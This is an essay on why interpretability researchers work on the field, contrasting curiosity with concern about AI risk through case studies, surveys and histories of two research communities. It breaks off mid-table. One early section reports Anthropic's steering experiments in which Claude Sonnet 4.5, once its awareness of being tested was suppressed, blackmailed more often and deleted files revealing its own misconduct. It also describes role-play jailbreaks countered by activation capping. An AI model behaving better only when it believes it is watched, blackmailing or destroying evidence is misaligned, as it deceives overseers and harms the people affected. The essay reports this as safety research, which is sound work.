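Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic provides more recent evidence than Newton or Darwin. Nanda and colleagues, who discussed methods with Lindsey, report that the team's five members start with an interesting question or a strange behaviour and try things until they understand it. They might read a model's features, train probes, steer the model or write the beginning of its answer. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful before then, and is wary of focusing on them too much.

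By this account, the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested began with someone wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The model blackmailed more often, and its measured rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues use the project as an example of both Lindsey's exploratory style and a focused project that starts with a safety goal and a proxy task. Both descriptions can be true, since the first concerns how the team found the effect and the second why it mattered. However, the team wasn't entirely free to explore, because it was helping to audit a model before release.

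The project also shows how a target can hinder research. Several steering directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but didn't make it blackmail anyone. A team that only wanted to eliminate those mentions could have stopped there. Trying to maximise blackmail would have been worse, because the team might have found a direction that simply made the model behave badly. The researchers needed to suppress the model's awareness of being tested and then honestly observe what it did.

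Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on testing the model, shows that the effect was less consistent than the 8% figure suggests. Steering raised misbehaviour from none to one or a few cases out of 50 in a test of whether the model would sabotage research, but misbehaviour stayed at zero in a test involving financial crimes. Even where steering worked best, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than the older Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that awareness of testing explained part of the model's good behaviour, and that the model had also improved in other ways.

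It is also unclear what the steering did. In one scenario, the model normally refused to delete files that would reveal its own misconduct. When steered, it deleted them without discussing the decision, although unsteered models usually discuss such decisions when they misbehave. Anthropic suggests the steering may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have impaired its reasoning.

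Nanda also said in his talk that the field's ambitious reverse-engineering had been basically useless in this case, and that subtracting the difference between two prompts had worked. However, the system card reports that in a separate set of automated audits, Anthropic found at least two directions that increased several kinds of concerning behaviour when suppressed. One came from contrasting prompts about fictional and real scenarios. The other was a sparse autoencoder feature for fake or suspicious content, which had become more active on some of the tests during training. Sparse autoencoders are far from explaining a model completely, but many researchers developed them in the hope that they would.

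### What is the Assistant?

Lindsey's other example is a better test of undirected curiosity. According to Nanda and colleagues, a group led by Christina Lu began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the helpful character a chatbot normally plays. They spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before noticing a promising direction in the model's activations. Nanda and colleagues think the project might have made no progress if the group had looked for proxy tasks from the beginning.

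In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues asked three language models to play 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a bard, and recorded the models' average activations for each one. They then looked for the directions along which these averages differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters to roles such as evaluator and reviewer, and the model's ordinary Assistant character lay almost at the evaluator end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the average activations for the ordinary Assistant and those for the other characters.

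They found that models stayed close to the Assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away when simulated users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. Models that had drifted were also more likely to answer a harmful request.

This led to a practical method called activation capping, which the researchers write as

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

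Here *h* is the model's activation, *v* is the Assistant direction, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how far the activation lies along that direction, and *τ* is the lowest value allowed. Suppose *v* has length 1 and *τ* is 5. If ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is 3, the formula adds 2*v* to *h*, which raises the value to 5. If it is 7, the formula leaves *h* unchanged. The intervention therefore affects the model only when it has drifted too far from the Assistant direction.

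Lu and colleagues tried this on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a harmful character. These had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% in the two models where they tested it, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. They chose the best settings using the same kinds of tests, so the benefit may be somewhat smaller elsewhere.

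The paper supports the claim that the project produced something useful, but the story of aimless exploration comes only from Nanda and colleagues. The paper presents the project as an investigation of whether the Assistant corresponds to a direction or region in the model's activations. The two accounts don't conflict, since scientists often tidy up the history of a project when they publish it. Nanda's rules also wouldn't necessarily have ended the project, because they allow researchers to continue past two weeks if they see signs of progress.

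Nanda and colleagues attribute the Lindsey team's success partly to unusual access. Its members are among the first to look inside new models and can use private data such as training records, so they have a good chance of finding something interesting wherever they look. This access helps explain the Sonnet result, which outsiders could not have obtained, but not the Assistant Axis, because Lu and colleagues used models whose weights anyone can download.

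The other explanation is excellent research taste, which is harder to test. People usually judge a researcher's taste by the projects that worked, so successful researchers naturally seem to have it. To test this fairly, someone would have to rate researchers' taste before their projects began. These two cases are also a selected sample, like Newton and Darwin. Nanda and colleagues chose them as examples of good work, and don't list the questions that Lindsey's team explored without result.

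### Understanding and use together

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that high-scoring projects will crowd out explanatory ones, which is another reason to protect curiosity. It imagines two scoreboards, one for whether researchers learned something real about a model and one for whether they improved a chosen result. Its main example is a tool that uses one language model to put another's activations into words. The tool's developers admit that it can describe structure that isn't there, so a monitor built on it might report thoughts the model never had.

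The Sonnet case gives this worry some support. Steering changed the score, but Anthropic wrote that it did not yet understand the mechanism. Until researchers understand it, they will have difficulty interpreting the score or judging how much of the new misbehaviour the model would have shown in real use. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that relying only on methods that never look inside a model would discourage people from working out how dangerous behaviour arises.

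The Assistant Axis suggests that researchers don't need to choose between the two measures of success, although the critique ends by saying they should. Lu and colleagues learned something about how models represent characters and used it to make two models safer.

The political scientist Donald Stokes called this kind of work "use-inspired basic research" in his 1997 book *Pasteur's Quadrant*. He objected to placing all research on a single line from basic to applied, as if more of one meant less of the other. He asked separately whether researchers seek fundamental understanding and whether they have a use in mind. The physicist Niels Bohr sought understanding without considering its use, while Thomas Edison wanted working inventions and had little interest in the underlying science. Louis Pasteur wanted both. He studied fermentation to help producers whose alcohol was spoiling, and that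 work helped to found microbiology.

Bau's questions about the nature of thought are closest to Bohr's kind of work, since he would pursue them without a practical reason. Ngo, Gao and Lindsey belong with Pasteur, as do many of the projects that Nanda's team recommends. They disagree about how clearly a researcher must see the use before starting, which Stokes's scheme doesn't settle. Pasteur could check whether the alcohol still spoiled, but nobody can yet check whether a method prevents a catastrophe. Nanda therefore wants researchers to test themselves on substitute tasks, while Ngo fears that they will end up working on those tasks instead of on preventing a catastrophe.

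## How common the motive is and how it relates to performance

Nanda and colleagues think too many interpretability researchers follow their curiosity, while Ngo worries that planning for impact steers people away from it. Nobody seems to have counted how many researchers are motivated by curiosity, and no published survey of people in interpretability or alignment appears to separate it from concern about risk. Existing interviews are mostly about other questions, and the best measurements of this motive come from studies of scientists in other fields.

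### What AI researchers told interviewers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and its risks. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of them at random from submissions to two large machine learning conferences and found the other five through recommendations. The random selection makes this a better sample than most, but it is a sample of machine learning researchers in general, and only 41% of those interviewed had heard of AI alignment.

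Gates asked some of the researchers whether they would be interested in working on alignment, and why. Of the 55 who answered, 13 (24%) were potentially interested. The true share is probably lower, because Gates tended to skip the question with people who had already rejected the arguments for risk. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more about the problem, or would need a more specific research question or better incentives. A specific question might appeal to someone's curiosity, as it did to Aaronson's, but a busy researcher with no strong feelings about the subject would need one too. Some of those who weren't interested said they would want to see examples of the danger in existing systems, which suggests that evidence of risk could have changed their minds.

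In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Marius Hobbhahn (2022) describes 100 to 200 conversations, mostly with PhD students. Academics took him less seriously when he began with the risk of extinction. They were more likely to find the topic interesting when he began with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of seeing inside a neural network.

Hobbhahn's technical pitches were also about danger, so the response to them doesn't show that academics are more curious than worried. In one, he asked people to imagine a successor to GPT-3 ten years later and what could go wrong if nobody understood it. He says this was usually enough to make them think "someone should work on this". He gives no counts, and people who stop to talk at a poster about AI safety are presumably more interested than those who walk past. A commenter who had discussed the subject with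 30 to 50 academics found conservative ones quite responsive to arguments about extinction, so the best opening may depend on the audience.

Hobbhahn also found that interest rarely led people to change what they did. Many preferred to describe their existing research as AI safety. They needed publications and citations, which they knew safety work might not bring. For this reason, a student who is fascinated by alignment and one who is frightened by it may both keep their current research, and anyone who judged motives from research topics would miss them both.

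*Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, is based on interviews with 17 safety specialists between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked what the first human-level AI would be like, how it might cause a catastrophe, what could prevent one and what mistakes the safety community had made, but not why the specialists did their work. The interviewer approached only people who took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, which ruled out anyone motivated by curiosity alone.

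Even so, when the interviewer asked how the safety community might prevent a disaster, one of the main answers was to help build a fundamental science of AI. Mechanistic interpretability was among the research directions that excited the specialists most. People who fear a catastrophe can evidently recommend the same basic science that a curious person would choose. A handful of the specialists objected to the interview project because they thought people in AI safety already spend too much time on theories of impact.

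In *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research*, Bell, Lincroft and colleagues (2025) at Northeastern University invite researchers to a 15-to-30-minute interview about their experiences with mechanistic interpretability, the difficulties they run into and what they use it for. The answers may contain hints about motive, but motive isn't one of the study's stated subjects.

### An impression that curiosity dominates

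Nanda and colleagues make the most direct statement about how common curiosity is, near the end of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their "sense" is that most people in the field do not take a pragmatic approach and "favour curiosity-driven basic science". This impression deserves some weight because they work in the field and supervise newcomers to it, but they were also arguing for a change of direction, which may have made them more likely to notice curiosity-driven work.

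Their impression is also about what researchers do rather than why they do it. Their own team's pursuit of complete reverse-engineering looked curiosity-driven, but according to a footnote, the team hoped all along that it would help AGI go well.

In another footnote, Nanda and colleagues say that safety researchers interested in empirical science seem historically to have been more likely to go into mechanistic interpretability. If so, many people in the field may have chosen safety out of concern and then interpretability because it suited their tastes.

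### How Nanda chose his field

Nanda fits that description himself. In *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, a 2023 interview with The Inside View, he says he decided to work on alignment long before he became excited about it. He had read the early arguments for AI risk and they made sense to him. Many of his friends belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. But for a long time he saw alignment as an abstract problem that might matter in 100 years. After studying mathematics at Cambridge he nearly went into finance, but instead spent a year on internships at three organisations, where none of the work really suited him.

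He then joined Anthropic to work with Olah, although he worried that interpretability would be too narrow and tedious for him to enjoy. Positive feedback from Olah on an early contribution made him less insecure. He became sure that he wanted to do this work long term only after he had left Anthropic and had some success on his own, especially with the modular-addition network. He went into alignment because he was concerned about risk, but he seems to have stayed in interpretability because he enjoyed it and was successful. He was also excited that the field was small enough for him to become one of its top researchers within a year. Ambition and the pleasure of being good at something both seem to have mattered to him, and a survey that offered only curiosity and fear as answers would miss them.

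Nanda says that liking interpretability and being good at it is a "ridiculous multiplier of my productivity". He says he couldn't imagine doing anything else, even if he became convinced that scalable oversight (the study of how to supervise AI systems even when they are smarter than their supervisors) was twice as impactful. In that case, staying in interpretability would reduce risk more than switching only if he were more than twice as productive there as he would be in scalable oversight. He didn't estimate the multiplier.

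He also said that he sometimes tries to confirm a hypothesis and sometimes tries to break it. When he is too confused to have one, he plots things and follows whatever he is curious about "in a fairly undirected fuzzy way". He said this undirected exploration had been the most productive for him and had led to what felt like his biggest insights. This is one person's recollection, and two years later he and his colleagues recommended a time limit for this kind of work.

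His advice to others shifted as well. In 2023 he wanted people to give more weight to what excited them, because many came from effective altruism and were "overly self-flagellating". By December 2025 his team expected the field to do too much of the research that its members found most appealing. Without a survey, it's hard to tell whether the people in the field had changed, he was thinking of different people, or he had changed his mind about the same ones.

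### What scientists give up to do science

Job offers can show what people value without relying on what they tell an interviewer. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, investigated whether jobs that involve more science pay less. Comparing different people's salaries can be misleading, because the best researchers may get both higher pay and more scientific freedom. Suppose a star biologist is offered $100,000 by a company that encourages research and $110,000 by one that doesn't, while a weaker biologist is offered $70,000 and $80,000 by the same two companies. If the star takes the research job and the weaker biologist takes the other, research will seem to pay $20,000 more, even though each would earn $10,000 less by choosing the research job.

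Stern avoided this problem by comparing the multiple job offers that each postdoctoral biologist received before accepting one. Among the same person's offers, the more scientific jobs paid less, even when Stern looked only at jobs outside universities. The result depended critically on comparing offers to the same person. Strictly speaking, the result shows what employers thought they could pay, but employers who badly misjudged scientists' preferences would presumably have trouble hiring them.

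Economists could study AI researchers in the same way, but they would have to work out why the researchers accepted lower pay. Someone who turns down a well-paid job building products to do alignment theory at a non-profit may want more interesting problems, a chance to reduce risk, or both. The best comparison would be between two offers that seem equally important for safety, only one of which lets the researcher choose their own problems.

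### Curiosity and patents

Sauermann and Cohen (2010), in *What Makes Them Tick?*, examined whether scientists' performance varies with what they want from a job. They used a National Science Foundation survey that 1,707 people with doctorates answered in 2001 and 2003. All worked full-time in research and development at private US companies. In 2001, respondents rated the importance of seven job features from 1 (not important at all) to 4 (very important). In 2003, they reported how many US patent applications had named them as an inventor in the previous five years. The average was 3.66, and 40% had none.

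| What people want from a job | Average rating | Patent applications when the rating is one standard deviation higher | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual challenge and independence | 3.75 and 3.56 | 19% more | Yes |
| Salary | 3.49 | 16% more | Yes |
| Advancement | 3.42 | 4% more | No |
| Job security | 3.40 | 6% fewer | No |
| Responsibility | 3.35 | 11% fewer | Yes |
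| Contribution to society | 3.25 | Almost no difference | No |

A standard deviation is roughly half a point. The comparisons control for field, experience, industry and several other factors. Sauermann and Cohen averaged the ratings for challenge and independence because people who valued one tended to value the other and both had very similar effects. This average has a coefficient of 0.391 and a standard deviation of 0.45, so the predicted number of applications is e<sup>0.391 × 0.45</sup> ≈ 1.19 times as high when the average is one standard deviation higher. The other percentages follow from the published coefficients in the same way.

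Intellectual challenge had the highest average rating, and more than half of the scientists gave it the maximum. If AI researchers are similar, nearly all of them will say they value interesting problems, so there is little point in asking. Scientists who rated challenge higher also tended to rate contribution to society higher (a correlation of 0.32), so many of them, like Nanda, had both motives.

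People who wanted a challenge produced more patents, and longer working hours explain little of the difference. The model predicts 87% more patent applications at 59 hours a week than at 40, but allowing for hours hardly changed the figure for challenge and independence. Attendance at professional meetings didn't explain the difference either. In R&D World's *Want Innovation?*, Sauermann suggests that a desire for challenge may lead people to choose more promising projects or make them more curious. He and Cohen could not test these explanations with the survey data.

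Another possibility is that some companies both attract people who like a challenge and patent a lot. Sauermann and Cohen checked this by comparing colleagues within companies, using the 1,163 people who shared an employer with someone else in the sample. The coefficient for challenge and independence fell only from 0.54 to 0.45, while the one for salary fell from 0.34 to 0.18. Leaving out the 2.3% of people with more than 20 applications had a larger effect, reducing the coefficient for challenge and independence to 0.25, or about 12% more applications instead of 19%.

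The relationship may also run the other way, since success could give people a taste for hard problems. Sauermann and Cohen tried to guard against this by using ratings from 2001 and patent counts from 2003, but the counts went back five years and so included applications made before the ratings. More reassuringly, how much people patented did not predict any change in their ratings between the two surveys. Talent is harder to rule out as an explanation. Able people may both enjoy a challenge and invent more, and the main measure of ability, the quality of each person's doctoral programme, is crude.

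### From patents to AI safety

These results give modest support to Nanda's view that enjoyment makes researchers more productive, but they suggest a smaller effect than he seems to have in mind. Even for two people two standard deviations apart on challenge and independence, the model predicts a difference of about 42%, well short of the doubling that would justify staying in a field half as useful. The comparison is very rough, because wanting a challenge is different from loving one particular subject, and Nanda's multiplier also includes being good at it. The data are also more than 20 years old and come from companies, whereas many AI safety researchers work at non-profits and universities.

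More patents do not necessarily mean more useful inventions, so Sauermann and Cohen also counted the patents that companies had licensed or turned into products. They found a similar pattern for challenge, independence and salary. The nearest equivalent in AI safety would be counting the methods that developers adopt, but they might adopt a method because it is cheap or makes a product more reliable, even if it does nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

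Concern for others may still help research. The margin of error for contribution to society runs from about 9% fewer patent applications to 10% more. And a company's patents mainly serve the company, so a scientist who wants to help society has no particular reason to file more of them. But people who work on alignment because they fear a catastrophe believe their research bears directly on what they care about, which could make them try harder or choose better problems.

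Fear might also make researchers less inventive. Sauermann and Cohen cite psychological research suggesting that wanting security and avoiding threats can narrow the range of solutions people consider, while interest in the task itself encourages exploration. In their own data, scientists in basic and applied research who rated job security one standard deviation higher had about 10% fewer patent applications. But worrying about losing a job is very different from worrying about human extinction, and nobody seems to have tested whether worry about extinction has the same effect.

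## Whether curious and risk-motivated researchers choose different problems

If Kuhn was right that people's reasons for entering a science help determine which problems they take up, curious and risk-motivated researchers should choose different problems. Nobody can assign motives at random to test this, so the closest thing to a natural comparison is between two communities that began interpreting language models separately. Arguments about catastrophe drew many people into one of them.

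### Two communities, one subject

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) tell the history of both communities in *Mechanistic?*. The older one grew out of natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. By 2016 its members were publishing analyses of how much grammar neural networks had learned. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and it immediately became one of the most popular workshops at Association for Computational Linguistics conferences. Two years later the association gave interpretability its own track at its main conference.

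The newer community started with images. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer. Many researchers had come to distrust saliency maps by then. His group turned to language models in 2021, after moving to Anthropic. Others followed, many from outside NLP and some from outside machine learning. They often joined because they had heard that language models posed an existential risk and that deeper understanding could reduce it. The MATS training programme became a key point of entry.

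The two communities have somewhat different tastes. NLP researchers are more likely to borrow from linguistics and from automata theory, the study of simple abstract machines that read symbols one at a time. The newer community is more interested in circuits and in training dynamics, or how a network changes as it learns. One of its best-known discoveries is the induction head. When a model processes "ABABA", some of its attention heads locate an earlier "A" and others pick up what came after it, so the model predicts "B". NLP researchers had already described what many single heads do, but this discovery explained how heads work together.

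The methods overlap much more than these interests suggest:

| Topic or method | In NLP | In the newer community |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistics and automata theory | A long-standing interest | Niche but growing |
| Circuits | Some later work, inspired by the newer community | The main framework |
| Training dynamics | Several studies | A characteristic interest |
| Probes | In use since 2016 | In wide use |
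| Single neurons | Neurons for sentiment, grammar and bias | Neurons as parts of circuits |
| Directions in a model's activations | Analogies between words, from 2013 | Steering |
| Sparse features | Studies since 2018 | Sparse autoencoders, since 2023 |

Saphra and Wiegreffe see the newer community's goals and methods as a direct continuation of the older field's. Some NLP researchers made the same point more sharply at the time, in disputes over who had done what first.

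### Why the comparison reveals little about motive

Saphra and Wiegreffe sorted researchers by background, not motive. They count a paper as mechanistic interpretability if its lead authors entered through that community or the alignment community, and as NLP if the authors have close ties to the computational linguistics conferences. Their method would therefore place someone who went through MATS out of curiosity in the mechanistic interpretability community and an NLP professor worried about extinction in the NLP community.

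The communities also differ in ways that could easily explain their choice of topics. A person with a linguistics degree will tend to ask linguistic questions, whatever their view of AI risk. Charities connected with effective altruism have given millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability, which makes some projects easier to pay for. The newer community also often follows Anthropic's lead. When the company published promising results with sparse autoencoders in 2023, a flurry of similar work followed. A student who joined in may have been curious, worried about AI risk, or just keen to work on a popular topic.

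The newer community's topics aren't clear evidence of fear either. In 2024, its characteristic interests were circuits, training dynamics and sparse features. A safety researcher can give good reasons for studying any of these, but so can someone who only wants to know how learning works. If people chose problems out of concern about catastrophe, you might expect the community to stand out for its work on deception or hidden goals.

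Saphra and Wiegreffe write that "social responsibility, intellectual curiosity, and the possibility of improving our tools" motivate both communities. This is their impression, and both of them come from the older community. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, draw on the same history but describe the two groups as "united by the same goal: AI safety". They may be using "safety" broadly enough to include researchers who never think about extinction, since their example of trustworthy AI is a hiring system free of bias.

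### What citations can add

The largest analysis of interpretability papers covers mainly the older community. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) studied whether interpretability research influences the rest of NLP. They built a citation graph of 185,384 papers around two leading NLP conferences and surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

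They found that interpretability research had a good deal of influence on the rest of NLP. Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield. Of 456 papers from other areas that drew heavily on one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers, about a third proposed new methods, such as ways to reduce bias. The effect on NLP's biggest successes was weaker. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, 28 did not draw heavily on any interpretability work. Survey respondents saw a similar pattern. Some 72% thought interpretability very important for research on bias, but 31% thought it unimportant for engineering large language models.

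The survey also asked people why they considered the research important. The most popular reasons were understanding what models can and can't do (90%), explaining models to users (66%), making them more trustworthy (59%) and making them more capable (50%). None of these is specifically about catastrophe. Several people said interpretability doesn't need to influence anything, and one wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me." Others complained that the research wasn't useful enough. In a quarter of the replies about what was missing, people asked for a bigger picture, and one of them wanted less attention to "interesting individual behaviors". Researchers within a single community evidently disagree about how much usefulness matters.

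Mosbach and colleagues can't show whether the newer community chose different problems, because they left out machine learning conferences, the BlackboxNLP workshop and forums such as LessWrong, where much of its work appeared. Citations also show who used a result but not why they wanted it. Nobody seems to have run a proper test, which would involve asking researchers in both communities about their motives before they chose a project and then classifying what they chose.

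### Adding numbers with waves

Another test of the claim is what people worried about risk choose to study. Nanda went into alignment out of concern about risk, and his best-known early result is about the tiny network that does modular addition, or addition on a circle. On a circle with 113 positions, 55 + 71 makes 13, because the sum is 126 and the count starts again at 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the network on 30% of the possible pairs and worked out how it computed the answers.

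The method is easier to follow on a circle with 7 positions, where the network would have to output 2 for 5 + 4. Each step round the circle is a seventh of a full turn, or about 51.4°, so 5 becomes an angle of 257° and 4 becomes 206°. The two angles add up to 463°, which is a full turn plus 103°, and 103° is the angle for 2.

The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, which trace out waves as the number increases. It combines them using a formula from school trigonometry:

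cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Here *a* and *b* are the two numbers and *w* is the angle for one step. A similar formula gives the sine. The network then gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at zero and at every full turn, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

One wave is enough in theory, but some wrong answers come close. The network therefore uses several waves, each with a different value of *w*, and adds up the scores. For 5 + 4 on the small circle, two waves give:

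| Possible answer | Score when a step is 1/7 of a turn | Score when a step is 2/7 of a turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The second wave increases the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. This matters more on the larger circle, where a single wave would give the closest wrong answers a score of 0.998. The trained network used five waves. When Nanda and colleagues removed these waves from its scores, the network did no better than chance, and when they removed everything else, it did slightly better than with its scores intact.

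### What the puzzle was supposed to teach

The network soon memorised all its training pairs but kept failing on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it suddenly began to get the new pairs right too, which researchers call grokking. Larger models also sometimes acquire new behaviour abruptly, including reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people score it. Nanda and colleagues hoped to find something inside a network that changes gradually before the sudden change, so that developers could anticipate it.

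They succeeded in the small network. They measured how well it performed with only the five waves, and how much worse it did on its training pairs without them. By both measures, the new method began developing at about 1,400 passes, some 8,000 passes before the network began to improve sharply on new pairs. But the researchers knew which waves to measure only because they had already worked out how the finished network operated. They acknowledge that their measures are specific to small networks on this one task, and that they have no general way to predict when a sudden change will happen.

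A developer therefore can't use this result to get a warning about a dangerous model. When Nanda first published the work, he gave several reasons it might matter for alignment, but admitted that he had really done it because he was on holiday and got nerd-sniped, and that he had thought of the reasons afterwards. In a later review of his forum post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, he says its main value was to prove that researchers can recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network. He thinks people take too much interest in the algorithm itself. When a reader called the project some of the most significant alignment work in years, he replied that he wouldn't put it in that category.

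Researchers with other interests also studied modular addition. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) was funded by a cognitive science fund and the US National Science Foundation. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the analysis to related mathematical operations, to test whether different networks learn the same methods. In *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), researchers tried to explain how such algorithms develop during training, which they considered much less well understood than the finished algorithms. They also describe a second method for modular addition, called "Pizza" to distinguish it from the "Clock" method of adding angles. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the network as an example of a machine moving from rote memory to a grasp of the underlying principle, a topic closer to Bau's questions about the nature of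 thought than to plans for AI safety.

The puzzle also turned out to be closer to real models than it looked. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, a circle stretched into a spiral. The researchers propose that the models add using a version of the Clock method, and they tested this by changing the models' internal values and observing the effect on the answers.

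A reader could not tell from the titles of these papers alone which researchers were worried about AI, so the subject of a single paper is very poor evidence of its author's motive. The Alignment Research Center's work on random networks is another example. The centre expects catastrophe if developers do nothing, yet it sets problems that appeal to people with no interest in safety. Motives may still affect the choice of problems, since a worried researcher may spend less time on such puzzles overall.

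### When the aim stays the same

The Google DeepMind team can be compared before and after it changed direction in 2025. Its members and main aim stayed roughly the same, but their view of what would help changed.

According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team used to study a model's internals solely to understand the model. Its new scope is "mechanistic OR interpretability", which includes using a model's internals to monitor or steer it without understanding why that works, and explaining its behaviour without looking inside. This change is arguably larger than the difference between the two language-model communities, which shared most of their methods.

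Curiosity can also influence which problems people choose when they sincerely want to reduce risk, as the team's admitted bias towards "fancy" techniques suggests. The team recommends choosing problems by comparative advantage, meaning the work for which a person's skills give them the greatest edge. This is sensible advice, but people usually become skilled at things they enjoy, so a researcher who has enjoyed taking networks apart for years may well conclude that more of this work is needed.

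Others with the same aim, such as Gao, reached different conclusions. Barez and colleagues observe that priorities have diverged even within safety-driven research, and describe six orientations. Two are the pragmatic and ambitious approaches. In the other four, researchers study how models develop during training, trace the causes of a model's behaviour over time, ask models to explain themselves, or automate interpretation. Each of these orientations could satisfy a curious person and has a plausible connection to safety.

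Motive may matter more when people choose a field than when they choose a problem within it. Bengio, Hoogland and Murfet all changed what they worked on as they became more concerned about AI. But Hoogland then picked a theory that suited his training in physics, and Murfet kept using a theory that had attracted him before he thought it was useful. Taste and training did much to determine what they worked on within alignment. Three careers are too few to establish a general rule, but this pattern would explain why the two language-model communities resemble each other so closely.

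### Who would stay if safety opinion changed?

In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe suggested that if the alignment community turned away from mechanistic interpretability, many researchers might leave the field and some generous funding could disappear, but other researchers would probably continue. Some members of the alignment community were already questioning the field's value. Looking at who stays after such a change is a more promising test of motive than comparing topics, because people who are in the field only to reduce risk should leave when the work no longer seems to reduce it, while people who are curious about networks have a reason to stay.

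The debate that began in December 2025 has tested this only partially, because safety researchers did not reach a consensus against the field. Gao defended the ambitious approach within days, and the DeepMind team itself wanted some people to continue with basic science. Whether the team left the field is also unclear, since it still works with models' internals. The team says its new approach isn't really mechanistic interpretability, but that it doesn't particularly care what people call the team.

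Interest from outside safety appears to have continued. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), researchers who want a mathematical theory of how networks learn call mechanistic interpretability a "wonderful opportunity for symbiosis". They expect interpretability research to produce discoveries for their theory to explain. In return, they offer to make the field's hidden assumptions precise and test them, such as the assumption that networks build complicated computations out of simpler, separate parts.

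The older and newer communities have also moved closer together. By 2024, many NLP researchers had begun to call their own work mechanistic. In August 2025, Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire were bringing academic and industry researchers together to discuss the next five years, according to Potts. Barez and colleagues, who include Saphra, wrote in 2026 that previously scattered communities had increasingly converged under the name "mechanistic interpretability". Their survey is about safety, but they also give scientific curiosity as a reason for the research. They note that a network trained on chess or Go may have found solutions its developers never anticipated, and that people could learn these by studying it.

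None of this shows how many people left. Those who write papers and surveys about a field are mostly the ones who stayed, and some of the work published in 2026 must have started before the debate. No one seems to have published a count, and making one would be difficult. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda for 80,000 Hours, described a field that had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Yet when Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a database of academic papers, for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning", they found only 23 publications from 2024. They explain that much of the work appears on blogs and forums, and that many researchers call it something else. A fall in such a small number could mean that people had left or only that they had relabelled their work.

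It would be better to follow particular people, such as everyone who studied interpretability at MATS before December 2025, and record what they did next. The study would still need interviews to find out why they stayed or left. A curious researcher might leave for a newer, more interesting puzzle, and one worried about risk might stay, as Nanda expected to, because they enjoyed the work and were good at it.

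## Whether they hold their work to different standards

Interpretability researchers use at least three kinds of check on their work, and a result can pass one and fail another. Two researchers can therefore study the same circuit and disagree about whether they have explained it. Merton, by contrast, expected scientists with very different motives to accept the same checks.

Olah and colleagues wanted claims about a network that an experiment could disprove. Universities and conferences expect researchers to compare their methods with simpler ones, credit earlier work and submit to expert review. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues ask for success on a task that someone could describe without interpretability concepts.

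| Check | Mistake it catches | Mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A claim about one network that an experiment could disprove | A convincing story that makes wrong predictions | A true claim that holds for no other network |
| Academic norms | A result that a simpler method matches, or that someone published years ago | A new and careful result that nobody can use |
| Success on a task outside interpretability | A measure that keeps improving without helping anyone | A method that works for reasons nobody understands |

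### Teaching a probe nonsense

Language researchers learned from their own mistakes why simple comparisons matter. In the late 2010s they trained many probes to find grammar inside language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that, without proper experimental design, many of these methods seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Random representations contain no learned grammar, so the probes must have been measuring something else.

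*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to detect this problem. It studied ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers. Probes could read a word's part of speech from these numbers about 97% of the time. This accuracy could mean that ELMo had represented the grammar, or that the probe had learned to tag words during its own training.

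To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45. "Cat", for example, might be tagged as an adverb wherever it appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags from English, so a probe should get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang subtracted the probe's accuracy on the random tags from its accuracy on the real ones, and called the difference selectivity.

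| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
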